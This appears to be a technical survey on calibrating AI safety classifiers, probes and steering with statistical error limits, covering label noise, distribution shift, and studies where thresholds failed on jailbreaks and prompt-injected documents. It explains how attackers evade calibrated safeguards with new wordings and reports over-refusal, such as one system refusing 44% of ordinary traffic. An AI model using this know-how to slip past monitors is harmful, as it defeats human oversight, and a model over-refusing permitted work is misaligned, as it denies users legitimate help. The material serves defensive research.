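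Refusal rates can differ widely between sources of harmless prompts. Cunningham and colleagues compared systems with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the older type refused 0.07% and two newer designs refused under 0.04%. The newer designs therefore refused less than half as much traffic as the 0.1% limit allowed, and the developer could have caught more attacks without exceeding it.

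Validating on harmless prompts from the right source can't fix a filter whose scores don't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) tested filters on robot instructions that gave an ordinary task a harmful purpose, such as feeding a dog something that would make it sick. They reset the thresholds using harmless robot instructions. At false intervention rates of 1% to 3%, the robot still carried out 50% to 90% of the tasks whose harmful purpose was only implied. Most filters had to flag about 10% of harmless instructions to bring that share below 50%.

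### Separate limits for languages and topics

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports that false interventions rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, which could affect students and scientists. A developer who wants to protect these users needs a separate error limit for chemistry questions and a separate sample of harmless ones.

The number of examples needed depends on whether the groups share a threshold. Suppose the developer wants a 5% limit on missed harm in each of ten languages, with a total failure probability of 5%. If every language has its own threshold, any of the ten calculations could fail, so the developer allows each a 0.5% chance of failure and needs at least 104 harmful prompts per language. If all ten share one threshold, the developer can calculate a threshold for each language with a 5% chance of failure and deploy the strictest. This threshold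 breaks a limit only if the calculation fails for the language that actually needs the strictest one, so no correction is necessary and 59 harmful prompts per language are enough. However, sharing a threshold causes more over-refusal in the other nine languages.

Finer groups require many more prompts. Separate thresholds for every combination of ten languages and twenty topics would take at least 162 harmful prompts for each of the 200 combinations, or 32,400 in total. The developer should also define the groups before looking at the errors, because a group chosen for its many misses will look worse than it is, and a group chosen for having none will look better.

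### When some labels are wrong

Random mistakes in the labels usually make a calibrated safeguard too cautious. If each label of an error or non-error flips with probability η, a true error rate R appears as

R + η(1 − 2R)

With 5% of labels flipped, a true error rate of 3% looks like 7.7%. A developer with a 5% limit would reject this setting, and would probably reject a perfect one too, since its error rate would appear to be 5%.

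Several experiments show that labeling errors can make a system abstain much more often. *IntroConformal* (2026) calibrates a filter for false claims in image descriptions. Randomly flipping up to 15% of the labels left the true error rate below its limit but raised the abstention rate from 25% to 77%. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 1% of labels reduced the share of questions answered by only 1.9 percentage points, but flipping 10% cut it from 85% to 8.5%. *SCOPE* (2026), which calibrates models that judge which of two answers is better, found that many of its judges made almost no decisions once 20% of labels were wrong.

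Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they can hide a safeguard's errors. If a judge misses one in five of the harmful replies that get past the safeguard, a true rate of 6% looks like 4.8%, and the safeguard appears to meet a 5% limit. The judge and the safeguard may well miss the same cases, especially if they come from similar models or training data. Labels can also measure the wrong thing. The labels behind the email filter that Xiao examined recorded whether a fixed phrase appeared. The filter ranked emails almost perfectly by those labels, but it was barely better than chance at distinguishing legitimate emails from ones that made later agents follow a planted instruction.

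### Correcting for known label noise

The binomial rule is also too cautious when harmless requests end up in the harmful calibration set. The assistant rightly answers them, and the developer counts each answer as a miss. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, derived a correction. Let M_h be the share of requests *labelled* harmful that the assistant answers, and M_s the same share for requests labelled safe. Let m₀ be the proportion of truly harmful requests among those labelled harmful, and m₁ the proportion among those labelled safe. Then

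true missed-harm rate = M_h − (1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁) × (M_s − M_h)

Suppose the assistant answers 8% of the requests labelled harmful and 96% of those labelled safe, with m₀ = 95% and m₁ = 1%. The correction is 4.7 percentage points, so the true missed-harm rate is 3.3%. The adjusted rule takes an upper confidence bound on M_h, subtracts the correction, and selects the weakest setting for which the result is at most α. It estimates the M_h and M_s used in the correction from examples that were not used to train the score or set the threshold.

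The correction can greatly reduce over-refusal. In a constructed example from Yao and colleagues, 15% of the labels in each group are wrong. A cut-off that lets through 5% of the requests labelled harmful lets through only 0.6% of the truly harmful ones and refuses about 70% of safe requests. A cut-off that let through the full 5% of truly harmful requests would refuse about 36% of safe ones.

The rule is safe only if the developer does not overestimate the noise. If m₀ is 98% in the example above but the developer enters 95%, the true rate is 6.2%, not 3.3%. Even unbiased estimates of the noise don't preserve the guarantee, because they are too high about half the time. Yao and colleagues confirmed this failure in simulations, so they ask experts for cautious bounds. Specialists could, for example, recheck 300 prompts labelled harmful. If 15 are safe, the developer should enter a noise level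 of about 3%, the lower confidence bound, instead of the observed 5%.

The formula also assumes that label errors are unrelated to content within each true class, but annotators probably make most of their mistakes on borderline requests. If they label subtle harmful requests as safe, the harmful calibration set keeps only the obvious ones. The measured missed-harm rate is then too low, and the correction would lower it further.

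### AI judges as labellers

A developer who lets an AI judge label thousands of replies can use a smaller set of human labels to measure the judge's errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates two rates from the human labels: the true-positive rate (TPR), which here is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless replies that it flags. It then moves the error limit to

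α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

If a judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 2% of harmless ones, it should flag 6.4% of all replies when 5% are harmful, so the developer compares the judge's flag rate with 6.4%. The 90% and 2% are themselves estimates and need their own margin for error. If the judge never flags a harmless reply, for example, a flag rate of 6.4% means that 7.1% of replies are harmful. Estimating a false-positive rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 harmless replies with human labels.

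*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses human labels to set uncertainty thresholds that keep the judge's share of wrong verdicts below a chosen level. When its uncertainty is too high, the judge searches the web for evidence, and if the uncertainty remains too high, it passes the case to a person. When calibrating a safeguard, a developer could subtract the chosen level from the error limit to allow for the judge's mistakes. If at most 2% of verdicts are wrong, the true error rate can exceed the judged rate by at most two percentage points, however the mistakes are distributed, so a developer with a 5% limit would certify a judged rate of 3%. The human labels must cover replies produced at the candidate setting, because stronger steering may produce garbled text that the judge grades less accurately.

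### How laboratories chose their thresholds

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described how they set thresholds for some of their classifiers and probes. Their papers report error rates on separate test data but give no finite-sample guarantees for the thresholds.

The first system in *Constitutional Classifiers* shows why a developer should test the exact setting it plans to use. Anthropic set the thresholds to favour robustness, and the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Human testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on nearly all dangerous questions. A later system had usable refusal rates, but these testers hadn't attacked it.

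The later system had three caps on false interventions, one for each kind of prompt. Compared with the model alone, refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. On single WildChat questions, the false-intervention rate could be at most 5%. These caps applied to observed rates, with no margin for sampling error. The attack data used to choose the thresholds included the 5,681 attempts on which the paper reports a block rate of over 95%, which may have slightly inflated that figure.

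Cunningham and colleagues used two stages: a classifier that needs little compute examined all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a stronger one, which made the final decision. They set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and set the second to meet the WildChat target. When they later combined a probe with a classifier, they chose the weights on the same roughly 7,000 attack conversations they used to report the result. Equal weights did almost as well, so the resulting bias is probably small. They then ran the final system on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything, which is a good way to measure false interventions before users experience them.

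Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The researchers chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, weighting missed attacks by 5, false alarms on ordinary requests by 50, and false alarms on harmless security questions by 2. The training, validation and test sets shared no prompts, and the researchers deliberately used test prompts that differed in kind from the validation prompts. They trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

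They changed the weights once. With a weight of 1 for missed attacks, the probes missed too many. For the type of probe they eventually selected, the change had these effects on the test data:

| Weight on missed attacks | False alarms on ordinary requests | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8.6% |

Neither weight sets a limit on either type of error. The researchers also tried firm limits on false alarms but dropped them because the resulting jumps in the score were confusing. They used some long-context data, otherwise reserved for evaluation, in an automated search for better probe designs. They argue that this did little harm because the designs also performed well on a different model with different data.

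The researchers' validation set contained 8,283 harmless prompts, which would have been enough to certify a 0.5% limit on false alarms with δ = 5% if the probe flagged no more than 30 of them. The prompts would have to be independent, and the researchers would have to choose among the 100 trained versions using other data.

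## What a guarantee loses when deployment data differ from calibration data

When live requests differ from the calibration set, the error limit no longer holds as stated. A developer can keep part of the guarantee by bounding the size of the difference or knowing what kind of difference it is.

### The cost for a fixed setting

Total variation distance measures how far apart two populations of requests are. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two populations give to any one set of requests. Identical populations have a distance of 0, and populations with nothing in common have a distance of 1, or 100%. The requests that a fixed safeguard gets wrong form one such set, so their share can grow by at most the distance d:

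deployment risk ≤ α + d

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) proves the same inequality for graded losses between 0 and 1. With α = 1% and a distance of 5%, the bound is 6%. The real risk can come close to this bound. For example, if a new jailbreak that always works makes up 5% of harmful requests and the other 95% are as before, the rate of missed harm rises to 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%.

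The developer may instead know that no kind of request will become more than Γ (gamma) times as common as it was in the calibration population. Each error then counts at most Γ times as much, which gives a different bound:

deployment risk ≤ Γα

Either bound works with both the average and the high-probability guarantee, as long as the model and safeguard stay the same, so that a given request still leads to the same loss.

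Which bound is better depends on how the deployment data differ from the calibration data. The table assumes α = 1%, and its first row uses an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026).

| Change in the requests | Distance d | Largest increase Γ | α + d | Γα |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare group grows from 0.05% to 1% | 1% | 21 times | 2% | 21% |
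| One language grows from 40% to 80% | 40% | 2 times | 41% | 2% |
| A kind absent from calibration makes up 5% | 5% | unlimited | 6% | no bound |

A developer who expects a change can calibrate to a stricter limit in advance. Keeping missed harm within 5% in the first row would mean calibrating at 5% − 1% = 4% using the distance, or at 5%/21 = 0.24% using Γ. With δ = 5%, the 4% limit requires at least 74 harmful prompts for calibration and the 0.24% limit requires at least 1,257, compared with 59 when nothing changes. If the distance is 5% or more, the additive bound can't certify a 5% limit, however strict the calibration.

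An attacker with a single working jailbreak can break the cap on Γ by sending thousands of requests with a wording that almost never appeared in the calibration data. The distance bound still holds, but it becomes too loose to help. If attackers who use new wordings send 60% of all harmful requests, the distance can be 60%.

### Giving recent examples more weight

A log of requests collected over months contains some examples that resemble today's traffic and others that no longer do. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration example a weight w_i between 0 and 1, which is higher for examples that the developer trusts more. Farinhas and colleagues extended the method from prediction errors to any loss that moves in one direction as the setting changes. For losses between 0 and 1, the developer takes the smallest λ for which

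(Σ w_i L_i(λ) + 1) / (Σ w_i + 1) ≤ α

With all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary conformal risk control. The expected loss on the live request is then at most

α + Σ w̃_i d_i, where w̃_i = w_i / (Σ w_j + 1)

Here d_i measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence of requests would change, in total variation distance, if example i and the live request swapped places. If the data are exchangeable, d_i is zero. If the requests are independent, d_i is at most twice the distance between the population that example i came from and the live one. An earlier bound by Angelopoulos and colleagues for the unweighted rule sums the distances without averaging them, so 500 examples at a distance of 1% would add 500 percentage points.

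Suppose the population drifts by a distance of at most 0.01 percentage points with each request. With 1,000 equally weighted examples, the bound adds about 10 points to the limit. If each example is instead weighted by 0.99 raised to the power of its age in requests, the bound adds only about 2 points. But the weights then total only about 99, so the rule can't certify a limit below 1% even with no misses. With 0.999, the rule could certify limits down to 0.1% given enough data, but drift could add as much as 20 points.

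Sudden changes are harder to handle. If the population changes completely, the bound with weights based on 0.99 still adds 37 percentage points after 100 further labelled requests and 5 after 300.

Barber and colleagues tested the weights on two and a half years of data on electricity flow between two Australian states. With a 10% error limit, prediction intervals missed the true value 14.8% of the time without the weights and 11.0% of the time with them. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any trend over time, the unweighted error rate was 10.1%, so drift explains the excess errors.

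The developer must fix the weights without looking at the calibration examples. Suppose a safeguard misses 12 of 99 harmful requests. With equal weights, the left side of the rule is 13/100 = 13%, and the setting fails a 5% limit. If the developer gave the 12 misses a weight of zero, the left side would be 1/88 = 1.1%, and the setting would pass even though it still misses about one request in eight. The proof swaps the live request with a calibration example chosen at random according to the weights. This swap must be undetectable, but these weights reveal that the safeguard caught every example still in use. Weights based on age are safe because they do not depend on what a request contains. Farinhas and colleagues also allow weights that depend on the requests, but the distances must then compare the populations conditional on the weights.

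The bound uses the distance between the distributions of losses or scores, which can be much smaller than the distance between the distributions of texts. If users switch to a new language and the harm scores keep the same distribution, a guarantee for a cut-off on that score does not weaken. Weighting the calibration data usually reduces how much a guarantee weakens, but developers seldom know the distances needed to calculate that amount. Barber and colleagues argue that a rough idea of how the data have changed is enough to choose sensible weights.

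Age-based weights assume that recent requests resemble the next one, but attackers violate this assumption. Yesterday's traffic may be no more informative than last year's about a new jailbreak. Methods that learn from incoming labels can adapt to the jailbreak, but only after some attacks have got through.

### When only the mix of requests changes

In covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but each input still leads to errors at the same rate as before. A developer who knows how the mix of inputs changed can correct for it using the density ratio w(x), which is how common input x is in deployment divided by how common it was in the calibration population.

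Suppose 80% of the harmful calibration requests are in English and 20% are in French, but the split in deployment will be 50/50. English requests then get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and French requests get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

| | Calibration requests | Missed | Weight | Weighted requests | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 16 (2%) | 0.625 | 500 | 10 |
| French | 200 | 16 (8%) | 2.5 | 500 | 40 |
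| Total | 1,000 | 32 (3.2%) | | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |

*Invented counts, for illustration only.*

With an observed risk of 3.2%, the bound using Γ = 2.5 would be 8%, and the bound using a distance of 30% would be 33.2%. Reweighting uses extra knowledge to estimate the new risk itself at 5%, which is lower than both bounds.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced this correction for conformal prediction, and Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to risk control. For a live request x, the developer takes the smallest λ for which

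(Σ w(X_i) L_i(λ) + w(x)) / (Σ w(X_i) + w(x)) ≤ α

The setting now depends on the live request. In the example, the left side is 5.06% for an English request and 5.24% for a French one, so this setting fails a 5% limit for both. No setting would meet the limit for a very unusual request, with a weight above about 53, so the assistant would have to refuse it.

Unequal weights make the data less informative. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

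(Σ w(X_i))² / Σ w(X_i)²

The 1,000 requests in the example provide about as much information as 640 would. Tibshirani and colleagues saw the same effect in measurements of aircraft-wing noise after deliberately changing the mix of test cases. With a 10% limit, the error rate rose from 9.8% to 17.8% under the new mix. Weighting with the true density ratio lowered the average to 9.2%, but the results varied more across random splits.

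For a high-probability guarantee, Pournaderi shows that the largest density ratio often overstates how much the shift reduces the effective size of the calibration set. The reduction depends on the average ratio over the share α of deployment requests where the ratio is highest. In the rare-group example, the ratio reaches 21, but the change affects only about 1% of deployment requests. For α = 5%, the average is 5.2, so 10,000 calibration examples are equivalent to about 1,900 without the shift. Dividing by the largest ratio would give only about 480. The result requires a known upper limit on the ratio, which the largest ratio in a sample does not establish.

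Developers usually have to estimate the density ratio, which they can do without harm labels by training a classifier to distinguish live inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives input x a probability g of being live, the ratio is proportional to g/(1 − g). Errors in this estimate carry over into the guarantee. Barber and colleagues point out that reweighting by a density ratio can lose its guarantee even when the data never changed, whereas fixed weights keep their guarantee in that case.

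Reweighting cannot correct for inputs that the calibration population lacks. If German requests make up 5% of deployment and calibration contained none, the density ratio for German is infinite. Even if the developer reweights the English and French examples perfectly, the intervention could still fail on every German request, which would raise the overall error rate by as much as five percentage points. This problem is common with written requests because almost every long prompt is new. A developer therefore has to compare coarser features, such as language or topic, and assume that requests within each language or topic do not change between calibration and deployment.

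An attacker violates that assumption. Someone who rewrites a French chemistry question until it gets past the safeguard keeps its language and topic the same but makes the safeguard much more likely to miss it.

### Guarding against every change within a distance

A developer who can't describe how the data will change may still be willing to assume a limit on the size of the change, and can then calibrate for the worst population within that limit. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) gave an early guarantee of this kind for language models that look up documents before answering. Its theorem covers any bounded loss, including one that rises over some settings and falls over others, so it could also apply to a steering coefficient.

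They measure the change by Hellinger distance. Its square is 1 minus the sum of √(p(x)q(x)) over all inputs x, where p and q are the two populations' probabilities. If the calibration risk is R, the loss has standard deviation σ, and the distance is at most ρ, then the deployment risk is at most

R + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) · σ

plus a margin for sampling error. With a 1% error rate and no sampling error, the bound is 2.9% at a distance of 0.05, 5.7% at 0.1 and 14.1% at 0.2. A distance of 0.1 leaves room for about 2% of live requests to be of a kind that calibration never included, and a distance of 0.2 leaves room for about 8%.

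Kang and colleagues tested the bound on four text-generation datasets with Llama 2 7B, measuring loss by how little each answer overlapped with a reference answer. The bound held, grew about linearly with the distance, and stayed informative up to a distance of 0.2. But for rare errors, the formula gives a bound that grows faster than linearly, as the figures for a 1% error rate show.

The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the researchers created the shifted test sets by reweighting existing examples. They therefore knew the distance exactly, and no new kinds of input appeared. In a live system, the distance is unknown. The developer has to choose ρ before deployment, and nothing in the calibration data shows whether the choice is large enough. If an attack absent from the calibration data makes up more than about 8% of harmful requests, the distance exceeds 0.2.

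### When to decline a certificate

Sometimes the data can't support a guarantee. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study a question-answering system whose operator promises that, on a new mix of questions, at most a share α of the delivered answers will be wrong and the system will answer at least a share β of the questions. The operator has questions from both the old and new mixes, but only those from the old mix are labelled. The method either certifies a setting for both promises or declines to certify one.

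What the operator knows about the density ratio determines whether this can work:

- If the operator knows the ratio exactly, the method can certify a setting that meets both promises with some room to spare, given enough data.
- If the operator knows only an upper limit on the ratio, no valid method can be relied on to certify, however large the samples. Liu and colleagues prove this for α = β = 50% and any limit of 2 or more. There is always a case in which a good setting exists and the method declines at least half the time.
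- If the operator can divide the questions in advance into groups within which the ratio is constant, the method can estimate one ratio per group and allow for the estimation error.

The bound Γα remains valid, but the second result means that protecting against every change under the cap can force the method to reject settings that would have been fine.

Certification succeeds far less often when the ratios must be estimated. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,024 situations, each at least 1,000 times. Their method certified settings in 583 situations with known ratios, but in only 8 with estimated ratios. Neither version issued a wrong certificate. Standard weighted conformal prediction, which does not guarantee both promises together, issued certificates in 40 situations and broke the promises too often in all 40.

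In one simulated case, reliable certification took 16,384 examples with known ratios and about a million with estimated ratios. The two versions also differed in other ways, so the gap overstates the effect of estimation alone. With about a million examples, the method certified every time with 4 groups, 72% of the time with 8, and never with 16 or more. An operator who draws finer groups to make the assumption more realistic may therefore get no certificate.

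The researchers also tested a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories. The operator wanted at most 10% wrong answers and at least 60% of questions answered. The method declined in all 2,000 runs, 1,000 for each of two language models. The researchers later checked the labels and estimated that the models could answer only 5% and 21% of the questions within the error limit, so declining was right. With the weaker model, a simpler method that treated its estimates as exact reported success in 99.9% of runs, and almost 28% of the answers it delivered were wrong.

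A method can decline to certify only when its own tests show a problem. Liu and colleagues constructed a change in which the new questions within each group were increasingly ones the system got wrong. The density ratio stayed under its cap, and the method with estimated ratios couldn't detect the change and issued false certificates. The version with exact ratios for individual questions remained valid. An attacker creates this kind of change by keeping to familiar topics and searching for wordings that work.

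### Calibrating against named attacks

The developer can also build the attacker's choices into the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues define the loss on each example as the worst loss over a fixed set of alterations. For a chat assistant, the developer could prepare twenty rewrites of each harmful calibration request, such as a translation or a role-play version, and count the request as missed if the assistant answers any of them. With a cut-off on a fixed score, this loss still can't rise as λ grows, so ordinary conformal risk control applies.

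The limit then holds even if attackers always pick the most effective rewrite on the list. Meeting it can require a much stronger setting, because twenty rewrites that each get 1% of requests through could together get up to 20% through. The developer must know the attacker's methods in advance, and the underlying requests must still resemble those in the calibration set. The guarantee does not cover a rewrite that is missing from the list or a combination of two that are on it.

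## What happened to fixed settings when prompts, attacks or models changed

The bounds on distribution shift limit how far an error rate could move after deployment. Several research groups have fixed a threshold or a steering coefficient, changed the prompts, the attacks or the model, and measured how far the error rate moved. Many settings missed their targets by a factor of two or more, and the usual measure of a detector's quality did little to predict these misses.

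### How a score can rank well while its threshold fails

AUROC, the usual measure, depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but a fixed cut-off falls at a different place in that order.

In the diagram, each S is a safe request and each H is a harmful one, sorted from lowest to highest score. The safeguard acts on everything to the right of the bar.

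```
As calibrated:      S S S S S S S H S | H H H
All scores rise:    S S S S S | S S H S H H H
All scores fall:    S S S S S S S H S H H | H
```

The letters are in the same order in every row, and a harmful request outranks a safe one in 31 of the 32 possible pairs, so the AUROC is always 0.97. As calibrated, the safeguard stops none of the eight safe requests and misses one of the four harmful ones. It stops three safe requests after the scores rise and misses three harmful ones after they fall.

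Moving the threshold back fixes both failures. If the ranking had changed so that safe and harmful requests were thoroughly mixed, no threshold would work and the developer would need a better score. A developer whose safeguard misses its target therefore needs to know whether the ranking has failed or only the threshold.

### From curated prompts to real users' prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested five jailbreak detectors on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Four of the detectors use the model's internal signals, and the fifth detects improbable text. They set every threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied the same thresholds to safe prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' prompts.

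The MTK detector compares a prompt's activations with those of known safe and harmful examples. With the Dolly threshold, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the safe ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%, although one only reached 5.2%.

With only 200 calibration prompts, sampling error alone could push the true rate up to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded even that. The excess remained when the researchers compared the Dolly threshold with one set on equally few ToxicChat prompts, and when they removed WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak. Some WildChat prompts may still have been harmful, because an automatic system assigned their safety labels.

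MTK and a linear probe probably exceeded the target partly because the data used to build them overlapped with the calibration data. Dolly supplied 300 of the 800 safe examples used to build both detectors. The researchers excluded those exact prompts from calibration, but the Dolly prompts that remained were similar and got unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. Most of the other detectors also exceeded the target, though they did not use Dolly in this way.

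Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false-intervention rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also lowered MTK's average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. The higher detection rates had depended on flagging far more safe prompts than the 5% target allowed.

Even after recalibration, MTK could miss nearly all attacks of a given kind despite a high AUROC. For one kind of jailbreak on Llama 3, the AUROC was 0.918, but MTK caught only one attack in 500. This can happen when all the attacks get nearly the same score. Suppose each attack scores above 92% of safe prompts and below the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of safe prompts catches no attacks, while one that flags 9% catches all of them. A small error in the threshold can therefore greatly change how many attacks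 the detector catches. On Llama 2, MTK's detection rate for the same kind of attack rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-intervention rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

The gap between ranking and detection was larger at a stricter limit. With thresholds set for 1% false interventions, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although average AUROCs reached 0.962.

Tehabsim and colleagues also changed the examples that MTK uses for comparison, and reset the threshold after each change. On Llama 3, adding examples that resembled the missed jailbreak raised its detection from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average detection of the other eleven kinds from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered average detection of the other kinds from 47.2% to 9.5% and did not improve detection of the targeted one. Resetting the threshold controls only false interventions, so a developer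 who updates a detector's examples has to measure detection of each kind of attack again.

### From standalone prompts to documents

A prompt injection is an instruction planted in text that a model reads, such as an email. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three released injection detectors and a general language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, acting as a judge. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of the safe prompts in one public collection and kept it fixed for all other tests. The table shows the results for two of the detectors and the judge.

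| Test data | ProtectAI: attacks missed | ProtectAI: safe inputs flagged | Prompt Guard: attacks missed | Prompt Guard: safe inputs flagged | Judge: attacks missed | Judge: safe inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection used for calibration | 54.8% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 1.0% | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 13.6% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 16.6% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| Documents, some with harmful instructions | 65.0% | 39.7% | 21.7% | 14.5% | 46.7% | 0.1% |
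| Documents, some with instructions that change the task | 69.3% | 39.7% | 69.3% | 14.5% | 80.5% | 0.1% |
| Safe prompts with suspicious words | – | 46.0% | – | 19.2% | – | 2.9% |

*Prompt Guard is the version of Prompt Guard 2 with 86 million parameters.*

The third detector, a smaller version of Prompt Guard 2, missed between 8% and 97% of attacks. The change of data explains only part of these misses. Biswas set the thresholds to limit only false interventions, so all three detectors already missed more than half of the attacks in the calibration data. Their miss rates then rose on some of the new data and fell on the rest.

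False interventions give clearer evidence that a threshold did not transfer. ProtectAI flagged 1% of safe prompts but 40% of safe emails and tables. The 1% target was also uncertain because Biswas had only 399 safe prompts for calibration. With so few, the Neyman-Pearson rule with δ = 5% would have required a cut-off that none of them scored above.

ProtectAI and the judge both missed most of the instructions that changed the task, but for different reasons. ProtectAI's AUROC on these documents was 0.42, which is worse than guessing, so changing its threshold could not make it useful. The judge had an AUROC of 0.909 and flagged only 0.1% of safe documents. A lower threshold could have caught more attacks while staying within the 1% target, although we can't tell from the AUROC how many more.

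Biswas emphasises that the detectors gave the attacks they missed an average probability of 1% or less of being an attack. This is largely because a missed attack must score below the detector's threshold, and the thresholds were between 0.4% and 2.8%. Still, the result is a reason not to read such scores as probabilities. Checking them against outcomes for all inputs together might not reveal the problem. For Prompt Guard on documents with harmful instructions, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 6% across all 838 inputs, but 91% on the 60 that were attacks.

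Biswas ran the hidden instructions on two open models with no other defence, and about 42% of them worked. The success rate did not clearly differ between the instructions that the detectors had missed and those they had caught. The two larger detectors had missed between 53% and 68% of the attacks that worked.

### From one question set to a harder one

Kotte applied thresholds set on one data set to another in 16 combinations of model and data. For name extraction, thresholds set on news articles were applied to social media posts or Wikipedia text. Thresholds set on trivia questions were applied to questions from a search engine. The limit was an average error of 10% among delivered answers.

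The systems exceeded this limit in 14 of the 16 transfers. With a 3-billion-parameter model, for example, the average error on social media posts was 52%. The two systems that stayed within the limit delivered almost nothing.

The new tasks were too hard for such a tight limit. If the models had answered everything, their average error would have been 40% to 84%, so they had to withhold at least a third of their answers in the easiest case and more than four fifths in the hardest. A method that adjusted the threshold after each labelled answer also failed in 14 transfers.

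A more cautious monitor, which receives the correct answer to every question even when the system withholds its own answer, wrongly certified none of the 16 because it withheld every answer. On two easier data streams, it delivered 65% of answers on one and 97% on the other, where the limit was 40%.

These transfers are weak evidence about how much harm changing the data did. In Kotte's main tests, no setting for name extraction or question answering could be certified at 10% even on its own data set, so the thresholds were already unreliable before they were applied to new data. Also, none of these systems was a safeguard against harmful requests.

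### Steering tuned on ordinary requests

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four open models to refuse fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous. They compared five ways of building the steering vector, and included harmful requests paired with refusals so that the models would keep refusing harmful requests. They then chose the coefficient that gave the largest gap between the rates at which the model answered harmless and harmful requests on a validation set of 100 examples.

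Steering worked as intended on new requests of the same kind, raising the share of harmless requests answered by 4 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model and method. The table shows how safety changed, measured as the share of replies that a classifier did not rate as harmful.

| Model | Ordinary harmful requests: safe without steering | Change with steering, in points | With jailbreaks added: safe without steering | Change with steering, in points |
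|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

*Each range covers the five steering methods.*

Safety on ordinary harmful requests stayed about the same in most cases, but safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. The jailbreak test combined 100 harmful requests with only 25 jailbreaks, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain, though a fall in every combination is hard to attribute to chance.

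Goyal and Daumé looked for a cause in Qwen's activations and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak added lay close to harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore probably makes it more willing to answer the jailbroken ones too. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a two-dimensional plot of one layer.

A developer who calibrated these coefficients on ordinary harmful requests could have met a limit on missed harm and still released a model that was much easier to attack. Checking the model against a separate limit for jailbroken requests could have revealed the problem, though Goyal and Daumé caution that tuning on known jailbreaks may not protect against new ones.

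### Steering calibrated in chat and used in an agent

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested whether a steering coefficient has the same effect when a model works as an agent with tools as when it answers single questions. Pinto used steering to change how readily open models refuse, with about 200 prompts and at least five coefficients in each setting. Pinto then fitted a curve to the results to find the coefficient at which steering reached half its full effect.

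| Model | Half effect in chat | Half effect as an agent | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | +0.78 to +1.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −13.7 to −10.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −945 to −806 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | −1.3 to +0.8 |

The vectors still worked in the agent setting, but the coefficients calibrated in chat had to change. Llama needed a higher coefficient as an agent, so its chat coefficient would have been too weak. Qwen 7B and Gemma needed lower ones, so their chat coefficients would have steered them too strongly. Pinto had registered a prediction that Gemma would need a higher coefficient as an agent, but it needed one 38% lower.

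Comparing the agent and the chat model at a single coefficient would not have revealed this pattern. For Llama, steering had 7% as much effect on the agent as on the chat model at one coefficient, and 111% as much at another. In all five cases that Pinto checked this way, the effect looked weaker in the agent at some coefficients and stronger at others. Pinto therefore advises developers to test the whole range of coefficients in the setting where they will use the model.

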